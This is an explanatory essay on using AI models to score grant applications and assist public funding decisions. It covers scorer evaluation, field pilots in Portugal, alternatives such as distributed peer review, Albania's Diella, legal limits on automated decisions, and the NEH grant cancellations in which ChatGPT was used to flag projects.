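# Using AI to score grant applications and assist government decisions under priorities set by elected bodies

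## What it means to score applications with AI

A competitive grant is public money that a government body awards to some applicants after comparing their proposals. Research councils, arts agencies, city councils and ministries that support small firms all award such grants. Most of the work is in the comparison, because someone has to read every application, judge it against published standards and explain the result to unsuccessful applicants. Scoring applications with AI means giving part of that reading to a model, which receives an application and a written standard and returns a mark for each part of the standard. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses models to identify applications that are unlikely to succeed, and has people quickly check those rejections.

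### From a vote to a signature

An ordinary grant begins when an elected body (a parliament, a council or an elected executive) votes money for a stated purpose. The funder, the public body that awards the money and is legally responsible for each decision, then publishes a call for applications based on that purpose. The call lists the criteria, which are the qualities the funder will judge, such as feasibility. Each criterion has a weight, which is its share of the total score. The rubric is the written document that sets out the criteria and what earns each score. Staff check which applications are eligible, reviewers score the eligible ones, a panel ranks them, and an official signs the awards.

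Funders follow this outline in different ways. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes the British government's research money, academics score each proposal from 1 to 6, and proposals with low averages drop out. Panel members see those scores and comments, give their own marks from 0 to 10, then meet and agree a ranking without knowing how many proposals the money will cover. The process can take months. The latest call for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships closed on 9 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026), expert evaluation is due to end in mid-February 2027, and grant agreements are due to be signed in April and May. In the United States, a federal agency must run a merit review for discretionary awards unless a statute forbids it, under the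 eCFR's *Federal agency review of merit of proposals*, part of the online code of federal regulations.

A model could enter at almost any of these stages, though it would do quite different work at each.

| Stage | What a model could receive | What it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Elected body votes money and purposes | Nothing, if people are to choose the ends | Nothing |
| Funder writes the call | The stated purposes and draft criteria | A list of vague or overlapping criteria |
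| Staff check eligibility | The form, the attachments and the rules | Missing documents and failed conditions |
| Reviewers score | The application and the rubric | A score per criterion, with quoted evidence |
| Panel ranks | Reviewers' scores and comments | A summary of where reviewers disagree |
| Official signs | The decision and the panel's reasons | A draft letter to the applicant |

A model could save the most expert time at the reviewing stage, which is also where scores depend most on judgement. A funder might consider the model's score alongside those of the human reviewers. Or it might use the model for triage, an early sorting in which applications that score below a cut-off are rejected without full review.

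### The model and the scorer

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. It produces its output by probability, so the same application can earn a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Thelwall and colleagues used this variation by submitting each proposal several times with slightly different wording and averaging the scores. Four 4s and a 5, for example, average 4.2, which suggests a proposal slightly better than a 4.

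A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the UKRI experiment, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, did consistently worse than the best ordinary model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because all three were fairly small models that UKRI could run on a closed system. The reasoning models also ran so slowly that the researchers tried only one of their two sets of instructions on them.

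The scorer is the whole system that turns an application into scores, made up of the model, instructions, document handling and arithmetic. The parts other than the model matter a good deal. In the same experiment, a separate program had to convert most of the applications from PDF to plain text before any model could process them. The instructions listed six criteria, including the team's ability to deliver and the justification of costs. The models returned scores even though the researchers had only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application.

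Here is an invented case. A county council votes £2 million to protect homes from flooding, with preference for places that have flooded more than once in ten years. The residents of Mill Lane ask for £48,000 to fit barriers to 60 houses. The scorer returns this:

| Criterion and weight | Matching line of the rubric | Evidence quoted from the application | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need, 60% | 4: repeated flooding, with dates, but no official record | "Water entered 41 of our 60 homes in 2020 and again in 2024." | 4 |
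| Feasibility, 40% | 2: names the works but gives no price, supplier or plan for upkeep | "We will have barriers fitted over the summer." | 2 |

Ordinary code then calculates the weighted score: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. The quotations make checking quicker. A program can confirm that each quoted sentence occurs in the application, and a council officer can judge whether it supports the mark. The officer still has to check the 2 further, because that mark is based on missing information, and a quotation can't prove that something is missing. If the residents put their contractor's price in an attachment that was lost during document processing, the score is wrong even though the quoted sentence is accurate.

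### Ten applications, two scorers

A funder can test a scorer on applications that people have already reviewed in full. Suppose the reviewers ranked ten applications from A (best) to J (worst) and would have passed the top four. Two scorers then rank the same ten.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
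| Scorer X | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Scorer Y | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The usual version, Spearman's rho, squares the gap between each application's two ranks and adds up the squares. With n applications and a sum of S, rho = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)). Scorer X's squared gaps add up to 36, which gives 1 − 216/990, or about 0.78. Scorer Y's add up to 98, which gives about 0.41, so X is much the better scorer on this measure.

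Suppose the funder uses each scorer for triage and leaves the three lowest-scored applications unread. X discards D, H and J. Full review would have passed D, so D is a wrongful rejection, or false negative. Recall is the share of applications that full review would pass that also get through the screening. X lets through three of those four, so its recall is 75%. Y discards H, I and J, none of which full review would have passed, so its recall is 100%. Y ranks the strong applications badly, but that doesn't matter for triage because all of them get read. A funder that compared the scorers only on rank correlation would choose X, which is worse for triage.

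Models and people use the scale differently, so it is better to compare their rankings than their raw scores. On one UKRI engineering call with 524 proposals, human reviewers averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, and Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A cut-off of 4 would reject a fair number of proposals on the human scores but hardly any on the model's. The example also makes full review look more reliable than it is by treating its decisions as correct. UKRI's reviewers agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24, and another set of reviewers might have rejected D as well.

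### More applications for the same money

The question is pressing because funders are receiving many more applications. The most cited figures come from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, and from a comment article in *Nature* by its director, James Wilsdon, and Geraint Rees of University College London. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that total applications to 12 funders in six countries rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes the 57% as an average. If the 17% and 57% figures cover the same schemes, applications grew by about a third in 2025. Growth ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the Marie Curie fellowships.

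The 142% rise agrees with the official counts. The European Commission received 7,044 bids in 2022 (*Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions award €257 million to postdoctoral fellows in 2022*, 2023) and 17,066 in 2025. But 2022 was a low year. A notice circulated at the time by the European Office of Cyprus (EOC, 2022) lists 8,356 bids for 2021 and mentions a new rule in 2022 against resubmitting low-scoring proposals, which probably explains the dip. Measured from 2021, the rise is still 104%. The 2026 call then drew 21,627 bids for about 1,600 expected fellowships, a success rate near 7%, down from 17.5% in 2022. The Commission has since added money for more than 700 further researchers across two years and two schemes (*Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). Even if 700 extra places all went to this one call, only about one bid in nine would succeed.

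Wilsdon told RoRI's readers that generative AI is likely to account for "a significant portion" of the increase. The *Nature* article, as quoted by Times Higher Education, is more cautious, stating that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how volume and quality depend on AI use. That caution seems right, because there are other causes. Applications for the European Research Council's (ERC) Starting Grants rose 60% to 7,710 in the call that closed in October 2026, but ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* notes that the council had also widened eligibility. Applicants previously had to be two to seven years past their doctorate, and can now be anything up to ten years past it. Applications to the council's other schemes have levelled off. By the ERC's count, Advanced Grant applications rose only 3.9% in the 2026 call, and Consolidator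 Grant applications fell 2% (ERC 2026). In the United States, competition has also increased partly because fewer grants are being awarded. NIH (2026), the federal funder of medical research, reports 12.9% more project applications in fiscal 2025 and 20.5% fewer new or renewed awards.

The evidence that applicants are using the tools is firmer. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that examined 5,700 confidential US proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025 and found a sharp rise in LLM use since 2023. Proposals that relied more on AI were also more likely to win NIH funding, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*. Applicants will notice this correlation, even though it does not show that using AI helps.

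The pressure extends well beyond research. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for government services, from court claims to tax objections, in 11 jurisdictions. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI. They make no causal claim, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. They expect the worst problems where a service pays well and applying used to be difficult enough to deter people. Most grant programmes fit that description. In 21 of the 84 cases, the government responded by adding AI tools.

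Grant funders are considering similar uses of AI. Kristiina Tõnnisson, head of the Estonian Research Council, told ERR News that one option is to have AI rank applications and leave the bottom third without expert review. The measures UKRI has announced from October 2026 include a more cautious step, a trial comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made.

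Whether triage can work depends on how many weak applications there are to remove, and accounts of this conflict. The *Nature* paper reports that 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018, though Times Higher Education does not specify which funders the figure covers. Mari Moora, a former ERC panel member, told ERR News that she had seen many more dull and poor applications that AI had probably written. If the 5% figure is right for a funder that leaves a third of its applications unread, then of every 100 applications it would discard 33, at least 28 of which would have met the threshold. Most of those 28 would have lost anyway because so few applications can win, but the funder could not describe the discarded third as unfit for funding.

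### People choose the ends, the model applies them

The case for letting a model score public grants rests on a division of labour: people choose the ends, and the model applies them case by case. Part of the appeal is consistency. Human reviewers bring their own convictions, and Thelwall and colleagues point out that in a field with rival schools a score may depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. With a scorer, the council's preference for places that flood repeatedly would reach the nine-hundredth application in the same words as the first. (Which people may choose the ends is a legal matter, and one that the cancellation of US humanities grants in 2025 took to court.)

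Probably no one can write the goals down in full, though. UKRI calls sometimes carry a "highlight notice" for topics that the funder particularly welcomes, such as AI for social science. Thelwall and colleagues left these notices out of their instructions because they could not tell whether reviewers knew about them or how much weight reviewers gave them. A panel can work with a preference this vague, but someone writing instructions for a scorer has to give it a weight or leave it out, and either choice settles something the funder left open. Some goals also apply to the whole set of funded projects rather than to any single application. For example, a panel may want a balance between qualitative and quantitative projects, which a scorer that takes proposals one at a time cannot assess.

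The other doubt is whether a model will apply the ends faithfully, even when people have stated them well. Moora worries that "AI can only evaluate what it knows", and so it might mark down original ideas under a rubric that asks for originality. A model might also reward fluent prose when scoring feasibility, and Mill Lane's residents would then lose marks for writing plainly. Detecting this would take many applications, including some alike in substance but different in style, and people willing to score them independently.

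## Choosing which part of the decision to give to AI

A funder that wants help from a model has to choose which task to give it. Tasks differ in how serious a mistake would be, how likely a later stage is to catch it, and how easy the output is to verify. Some outputs are nearly impossible to verify without redoing the work.

### From checking documents to deciding

Checking documents is the smallest part of the decision a funder can give to AI. The model reads an invoice, and the system compares the total with the figure on the form. An officer can verify the result in seconds by opening the invoice, so a false alarm wastes little time. A missed mismatch is worse, because the funder may pay an ineligible claim, and staff will catch the mistake later only if they recheck items the system has cleared.

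AI summaries of applications are hard to verify. A reviewer can trace each sentence of a summary back to the application, but must read the whole application to find what the summary leaves out. One omission can lower every score based on the summary. Panel members can notice it if they have the original open, but not if they discuss only the summary.

Checking fit with the call means judging whether the money is meant for what the applicant requests. Fit is easy to verify when the call lists exclusions. If a flood-protection call excludes commercial buildings, the model can quote the sentence in which the applicant mentions a warehouse. When the call only describes a theme, two officers could disagree in good faith. A mistake can remove a good application before any expert sees it, so an officer should confirm each rejection, which takes minutes.

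In triage, the model assesses the quality of applications, and there is no factual answer to check its assessments against. Checking them fully would require the review that triage is meant to avoid. Nobody later in the process sees the discarded applications unless the funder reads a sample of them or, like La Caixa, has people look over the proposed rejections.

Delegating more of the decision to a model doesn't always increase the risk. A model used as one of several reviewers affects which proposals are funded as well as which are rejected, but its mistakes probably do less harm than in triage. If the model is one of four equally weighted reviewers and scores a proposal two points too low, the average falls by half a point, and the panel can see that the other three scores differ.

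Once the funder knows how many awards it can afford, the ranking determines who gets funded. Most ranking errors are harmless. If the budget covers 40 projects, swapping third and fourth place doesn't change who gets funded, but swapping 38th and 45th denies a grant to a project that should have received one. A panel can catch such errors by closely reading applications on both sides of the cutoff. If it reads only the model's top 40, it will find weak projects that got in but miss strong ones ranked lower.

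If the model makes the final decision, the funder has no later stage at which to catch a mistake. A rejected applicant has to appeal or go to court, and a bad award may come to light only in an audit, after the funder has paid out the money.

### Two schemes in Portugal

There is field evidence for the tasks at the cautious end. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe two systems they built for EU-funded programmes in Portugal. Both had been running for just over three months and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three reviewers had compared GPT-4o's summaries of ten business applications with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and gave GPT-4o 21 of the 30 votes. The team chose GPT-4o on that basis, then used it for invoices as well.

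One programme reimburses households for energy improvements such as new windows and solar panels. It had a budget of €30 million and drew about 80,000 applications with some 880,000 documents. Reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each application. An AI system converts the applicant's form into structured data, uses GPT-4o to extract details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total from the uploaded documents, and compares these details with the form. It marks mismatches, such as totals of €1,254 and €1,323, for a manual check and marks matching items as needing none. About a tenth of the documents arrived in formats the system did not support, and reviewers were notified to check those by hand. The system processed all 80,000 applications in under three weeks at an average of €0.09 each, or about €7,200 in total.

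Reviewer productivity rose 20.1%, and total evaluation time fell by more than two months. The team also tested the system on 200 applications containing about 7,000 fields. Reviewers could skip the manual check on 76% of the fields, and 88% of the outputs were accurate. Most of the errors were ones a reviewer would spot at once, such as misspellings and false alarms. Missed discrepancies, which are more serious, were rare.

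The 76% includes some fields where the output was obviously wrong, for example because of a misplaced digit. The test sampled each type of work equally, but insulation and water-saving measures made up less than 2% of real claims, so neither percentage describes the whole caseload. The evaluators had asked for few false alarms because each one adds manual work. A funder more worried about fraud would accept more false alarms to miss fewer discrepancies.

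Reviewers could skip about three-quarters of the checks but became only 20% more productive, which means they spent about 17% less time on each claim. If they skipped every check they could, and all checks took about equally long, the full set had taken up only a little over a fifth of their time (0.17 / 0.76 ≈ 0.22). It is also possible that some reviewers kept checking everything. Reviewers who had helped develop the tool liked it, and experienced reviewers who met it later often reported savings of up to 40%. Others struggled to use it, or lost confidence in it after errors that were mostly minor.

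The appeal rate fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system arrived, and requests to applicants for clarification fell from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that evaluators were making fewer mistakes. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The evaluation was already under way when the team joined, so they compared earlier claims with later ones. Reviewers had more practice by the later claims and would probably have become faster and more consistent anyway. If the later claims were simpler, appeals would have fallen without AI. Some applicants with recent decisions may also not have appealed yet. A funder could find out whether the tool reduces mistakes by using it on a random half of incoming claims and comparing the two halves over the same weeks.

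The other programme had €32 million to help small and medium-sized companies sell abroad. Its applications ran to more than 50 pages, and reviewers said summarising them was the biggest bottleneck. GPT-4o used the same guidelines as the human evaluators and saw only the sections they had selected for each task. It wrote summaries, looked for inconsistencies, classified each company's planned activities and proposed preliminary scores with reasons. Reviewers estimated that this could speed up their work by up to 30%.

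The evidence here is much thinner. On 50 past applications, the model's summaries and those of unaided reviewers had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 is the closest possible match). In the live call, where reviewers could see the model's summary, similarity rose to 0.99 across 11 applications, and the measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. The team presents this as better alignment, but a simpler reading is that reviewers kept the model's text almost word for word. We can't tell from the similarity scores whether they checked the text and found nothing to change or didn't check it.

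The team also had GPT-4o judge which activities qualified for funding in 764 past applications. Its agreement with individual reviewers ranged from 58% to 85%, with an average of about 78% when weighted by the number of applications each reviewer handled. With the same weighting, the reviewers accepted about 94% of the activities, so a rule that accepted everything would apparently have matched them better than GPT-4o did. Marques and colleagues report no comparison with reviewers for the preliminary scores, the part closest to judging merit.

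The home-energy claims suited automation better than the business applications, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the model. The correct answer to each check was already in a document, strict rules defined what counted as a match, and there were enough similar claims (80,000) to justify building the system. The business applications required judgement, and some of the reviewers' tasks depended on past applications or outside databases that the model could not access. A newer model would probably misread fewer scans, but it would still not have access to those databases.

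### Cutting the load without AI

Some of the problems with the home-energy claims arose because a website accepted almost any file, and the team recommended stricter file formats for future calls. Funders are also trying larger changes that don't require an AI model.

In distributed peer review, the applicants to a call review one another's proposals. It involves no AI and is a strong option for a funder whose main complaint is delay. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*, a report by the government team that runs experiments on research funding, describes a UKRI pilot that reached decisions about three months sooner, or 53 to 65% faster, than typical UKRI calls. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, a study with Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, also found a time saving of over 50%. These figures are not directly comparable with the Portuguese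 20%, because they measure the wait for a decision and the Portuguese figure measures reviewers' output.

Distributed review also brings in more readers. In the pilot, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, which is roughly what averaging alone would produce. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A value of 0.4 for three reviewers implies an r of about 0.18, which gives 0.67 for nine. By the same formula, adding a model as a fourth reviewer would raise reliability from 0.40 to roughly 0.47, provided its scores are as informative as a person's and its errors are independent of the other reviewers' errors. Six runs of the same model would not count as six reviewers, because the runs share most of their errors.

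Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* notes that nine reviewers are exceptionally hard to find by ordinary means. Distributed review finds them by having applicants score one another's proposals, which gives applicants more work. Most applicants in one trial did not think the load excessive, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025), but their proposals were shorter than usual, which may partly explain both this and the speed of the process. Reviewers work alone, so they can't question one another as panel members do. They are also scoring their rivals, so funders have to watch for tactically low marks.

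In staff desk rejection, the funder's own officers remove weak applications before expert review. Officers can lose good applications, just as a triage model can, but a manager can ask an officer to explain a rejection. Any proposal for AI triage should address whether the model would lose fewer good applications than trained officers for the same hours saved.

A partial lottery chooses at random among fundable applications near the funding cutoff. The panel doesn't have to argue over near-ties, but reviewers save little reading because they must first work out which applications are fundable. After running simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit judged that there wasn't enough evidence to call it a highly effective tool.

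Funders can also reduce the number of bids by narrowing a call's topic or limiting how many each institution may send. Such limits can work quickly. Bids for the Marie Curie fellowships fell by 16% in 2022, the year a new rule on resubmissions took effect. But a limit per institution leaves universities to do the sorting, and probably nobody counts the good proposals they reject.

UKRI intends to use most of these methods together. It receives 16,000 applications a year, and Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports that it wants to cut the median time for applicant-led grants from 195 days to 90. In September 2026 it set out eight measures, to begin in October:

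- managing demand, together with research organisations, for calls likely to attract many bids
- concentrating the money for government and societal priorities on larger, longer awards
- letting programme directors choose the assessment method that suits each call
- using interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards
- extending distributed peer review to more high-volume calls
- testing triage by staff, including desk rejection
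- trying out weighted criteria that balance excellence against a call's strategic aims
- exploring AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications

Only the last of these involves AI, and it will not affect live applications at first. UKRI has also promised to keep human judgement central to funding decisions, and it is exchanging information on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. According to UKRI's *Improving the funding service*, no single measure will suit every call, and one call may combine several. This approach is sensible, but if processing times halve by 2031, UKRI will have trouble working out which measure was responsible unless it randomises or staggers the introduction of some of them.

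### The case for wider use and the case against

Supporters usually begin with the argument that AI could reduce backlogs, which is weaker for grants than for benefits. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) suggests that AI could do preliminary document reviews for US disability benefits, where by its figures 30,000 people a year die waiting, and take routine work off immigration judges, who face millions of cases. Everyone who qualifies for disability benefits is entitled to them, so faster decisions get people money they are owed. Competitive grants have a fixed number of winners, so faster scoring lets applicants plan sooner but creates no extra awards. Both examples are also closer to document checking than to judging merit, so they lend little support to using AI to score merit.

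Supporters also value consistency, since the model scores every application under the same instructions. But the model's flaws also apply across the whole call. A harsh human reviewer hurts the dozen applicants they happen to get, while a model that scores plain writing too low hurts every plain writer who applies. Supporters reasonably reply that a funder can find a uniform flaw, correct it and rescore everyone, which it could never do with the individual habits of 300 reviewers. This reply holds only if the funder looks for the flaw before it pays out the money.

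Waiting to adopt AI also has risks. An agency that avoids AI until its backlog becomes a crisis will probably adopt it in a hurry, with less testing and fewer staff who understand it.

The main worry about giving part of the decision to AI is that officers who stop reading applications will get worse at judging them, and eventually won't be able to tell when the model is wrong. A defender of AI would reply that matching invoice numbers doesn't build expertise, and that automating it gives officers more time to judge applications. The Portuguese feedback fits this reply, since experienced reviewers were among those who found the tool most useful. But those reviewers had learned the job without it, and their successors won't have that experience unless the funder reserves some cases for people to assess unaided.

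Concentrated power seems to me the more serious objection in principle, though it gets less attention from grant funders.

Under ordinary review, a minister who wants to steer grants has to win over panels of people, some of whom will object, resign or talk to a newspaper. With an AI scorer, the minister might only need to change a few lines of instructions. Sanders and Schneier favour the technology, but they give the example of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, which introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

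They reply that the fault lay in the aims of the people in charge, and that the public can control those aims by electing better leaders and by requiring disclosure of each use, legally binding ethical rules and independent inspectors. But by their own account, the same administration fired inspectors general and avoided transparency requirements. A government inclined to misuse an AI scorer may also remove the safeguards around it. This is a reason to choose tasks for AI that leave many people with influence over the outcome, even where formal safeguards exist.

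### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has announced the most ambitious plan of this kind. It covers procurement, the government's purchase of goods and works, where officials compare bids against criteria much as they do with grant applications. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public tenders. Rama argued that limiting human discretion would reduce corruption, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The news site Firstpost reported that ministries would hand the power to award tenders to the platform step by step, and the German broadcaster DW quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

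There is no public sign that Diella awards tenders. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that nothing published shows the system makes decisions autonomously. The plan has moved a long way from having AI make decisions towards having it handle documents. In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders need not gather their papers again. A second system, Gjoni, is to join Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama's assurance that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually.

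Diella is not legally a minister either. On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the decrees behind the role. Its full reasoning, covered in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), describes Diella as a data-processing tool with no legal personality and leaves responsibility with the official who holds the power by law. The ruling was hardly an endorsement of the decrees, since the court held that it could not review them in the way the members had asked, and two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

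Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations are unproven and concern the officials' conduct, not Diella's output. But they expose the weak point in Rama's argument, because taking discretion away from ministries gives much of it to whoever builds and instructs the system.

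### Matching the task to the bottleneck

Which task to give to AI depends on where the backlog is, and an agency should often try a cheaper change first. No row in the table below gives the model the final decision, because only an appeal, a court or an audit could then correct a mistake.

| Where the work piles up | Try first | Then give the model | Keep with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or mismatched documents | Strict file formats, with a check at upload | Document checks | Every flagged item and a random sample of cleared ones |
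| Very long applications | A shorter form | Summaries with page references | Scoring, with the original open |
| Bids outside the call's purpose | A clearer list of exclusions | Fit checks that quote the mismatch | Confirmation of each exclusion |
| Too few reviewers | Distributed peer review | One score among several | Panel discussion and ranking |
| Far more bids than awards | Limits on bids per institution | Triage, after tests on past applications | A check of proposed rejections, and all awards |

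## Who may set the priorities, and within what limits

Whatever task a funder gives a model, someone has to write the instructions, and those instructions include choices about who should get the money. In a lawful scheme, each choice traces back to people voters can remove. That link is weakest at the last step, when someone turns a priority into a few lines of instructions that hardly anyone outside the funder will read.

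### From the statute to the prompt

An elected body sets the purpose of the funding through a statute or budget vote. The funder's call for applications can narrow that purpose but not replace it, and the rubric follows from the call. Using an AI scorer adds another step, because someone has to turn the rubric into a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives with each application. At each step the text becomes more specific and the person writing it has less authority.

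The invented county council voted to prefer places flooded more than once in ten years. Its rubric gives 4 out of 5 for need to a place with dated floods but no official record. This implies that a 5 requires an official record, which no councillor voted for. The prompt's writer might then change "repeated flooding, with dates" to "recorded flooding", perhaps only to save words. Mill Lane has no official record, so its need score might fall from 4 to 2. Its total would then fall from 3.2 to 2.0, and a cut-off of 3 would exclude it. The money would go to places that the council's engineers happened to visit, even though the published call had not changed.

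A supplier can cause the same shift with even less notice. Commercial models often run under standing instructions that the supplier wrote and the customer can't see, and suppliers retire old versions. If the replacement model applies "repeated" more strictly, the ranking changes without anyone at the council editing anything.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described an earlier form of this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers changed benefit rules while translating them into code, and in Colorado they built hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. These were in effect new policies that nobody had published for comment. A prompt is easier for an official to read than code, which should help, but anyone with access can also change it in a minute without a programmer.

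The official who approves the call should therefore also approve the prompt, the model version and any later change to either. This costs little. Staff can rescore the same few dozen old applications after each change and show the official which ones moved. (The saved versions also matter when an applicant asks for reasons or appeals.)

### What the law lets a machine decide

Some legal systems limit how much of a decision an authority may automate. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. A fixed-rate rebate for a listed heat pump could qualify, but a competitive grant could not, because deciding that one proposal is more feasible than another takes judgement.

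The German rule doesn't stop a model from advising the official who decides, so a funder could have a model score applications and an official sign each award and rejection. It is less clear how much the official must do before the decision is no longer fully automated in substance. It would be hard to say that an official who approves 500 rankings in an afternoon is exercising discretion.

The French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, took a different approach in a June 2018 decision on a data protection law. It accepted fully automated decisions about individuals under certain conditions. One is that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An LLM normally stays the same while in use, so a scorer built on a fixed version would probably satisfy this condition. A service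 whose supplier replaces the model without being asked fits poorly with the Council's reasoning, even though the algorithm has not revised itself. The Council also required the authority to be able to explain to the person how the system had handled their case, which is probably harder for an LLM to satisfy.

The United States has no general rule of this kind, and scholars there have argued over whether using an algorithm gives away officials' power. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies could use machine learning within existing law. US courts let Congress hand decisions to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Coglianese and Lehr thought machine learning fits this requirement well because people have to specify the system's objective mathematically before it can run. In their view, officials still control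 the goal, so the algorithm is more like a measuring instrument than a delegate.

Their argument is weaker for today's LLMs, which did not exist when they wrote. An LLM will answer a question even if nobody has defined its terms, so officials can get a score for every application without deciding what they are looking for. Something close to this happened at a US agency in 2025.

### The humanities grants case

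The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

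Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 and wrote its purposes and procedure into law. The chair makes the awards but, except for small grants, must normally wait for a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Expert panels and NEH staff review proposals before the council does. The statute directs NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. It also directs the chair to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

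In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, from DOGE's team for small agencies, met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects.

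Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then looked for more to cancel among the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from NEH's spreadsheet, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. His prompt asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required an answer that began with yes or no and was under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted it.

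These are some of the projects for which ChatGPT answered yes:

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| A pavilion for a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | It would "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
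| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognises the veterans' contributions |

ChatGPT answered no for a similar programme involving veterans in West Texas, and gave as its reason that "This initiative focuses on veterans."

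Fox copied these reasons into the lists he sent to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April McDonald replied that projects should keep their money where the stated reason showed no DEI component. But he conceded that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside NEH's email system. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McDonald later could not explain why some of them survived when similar grants did not.

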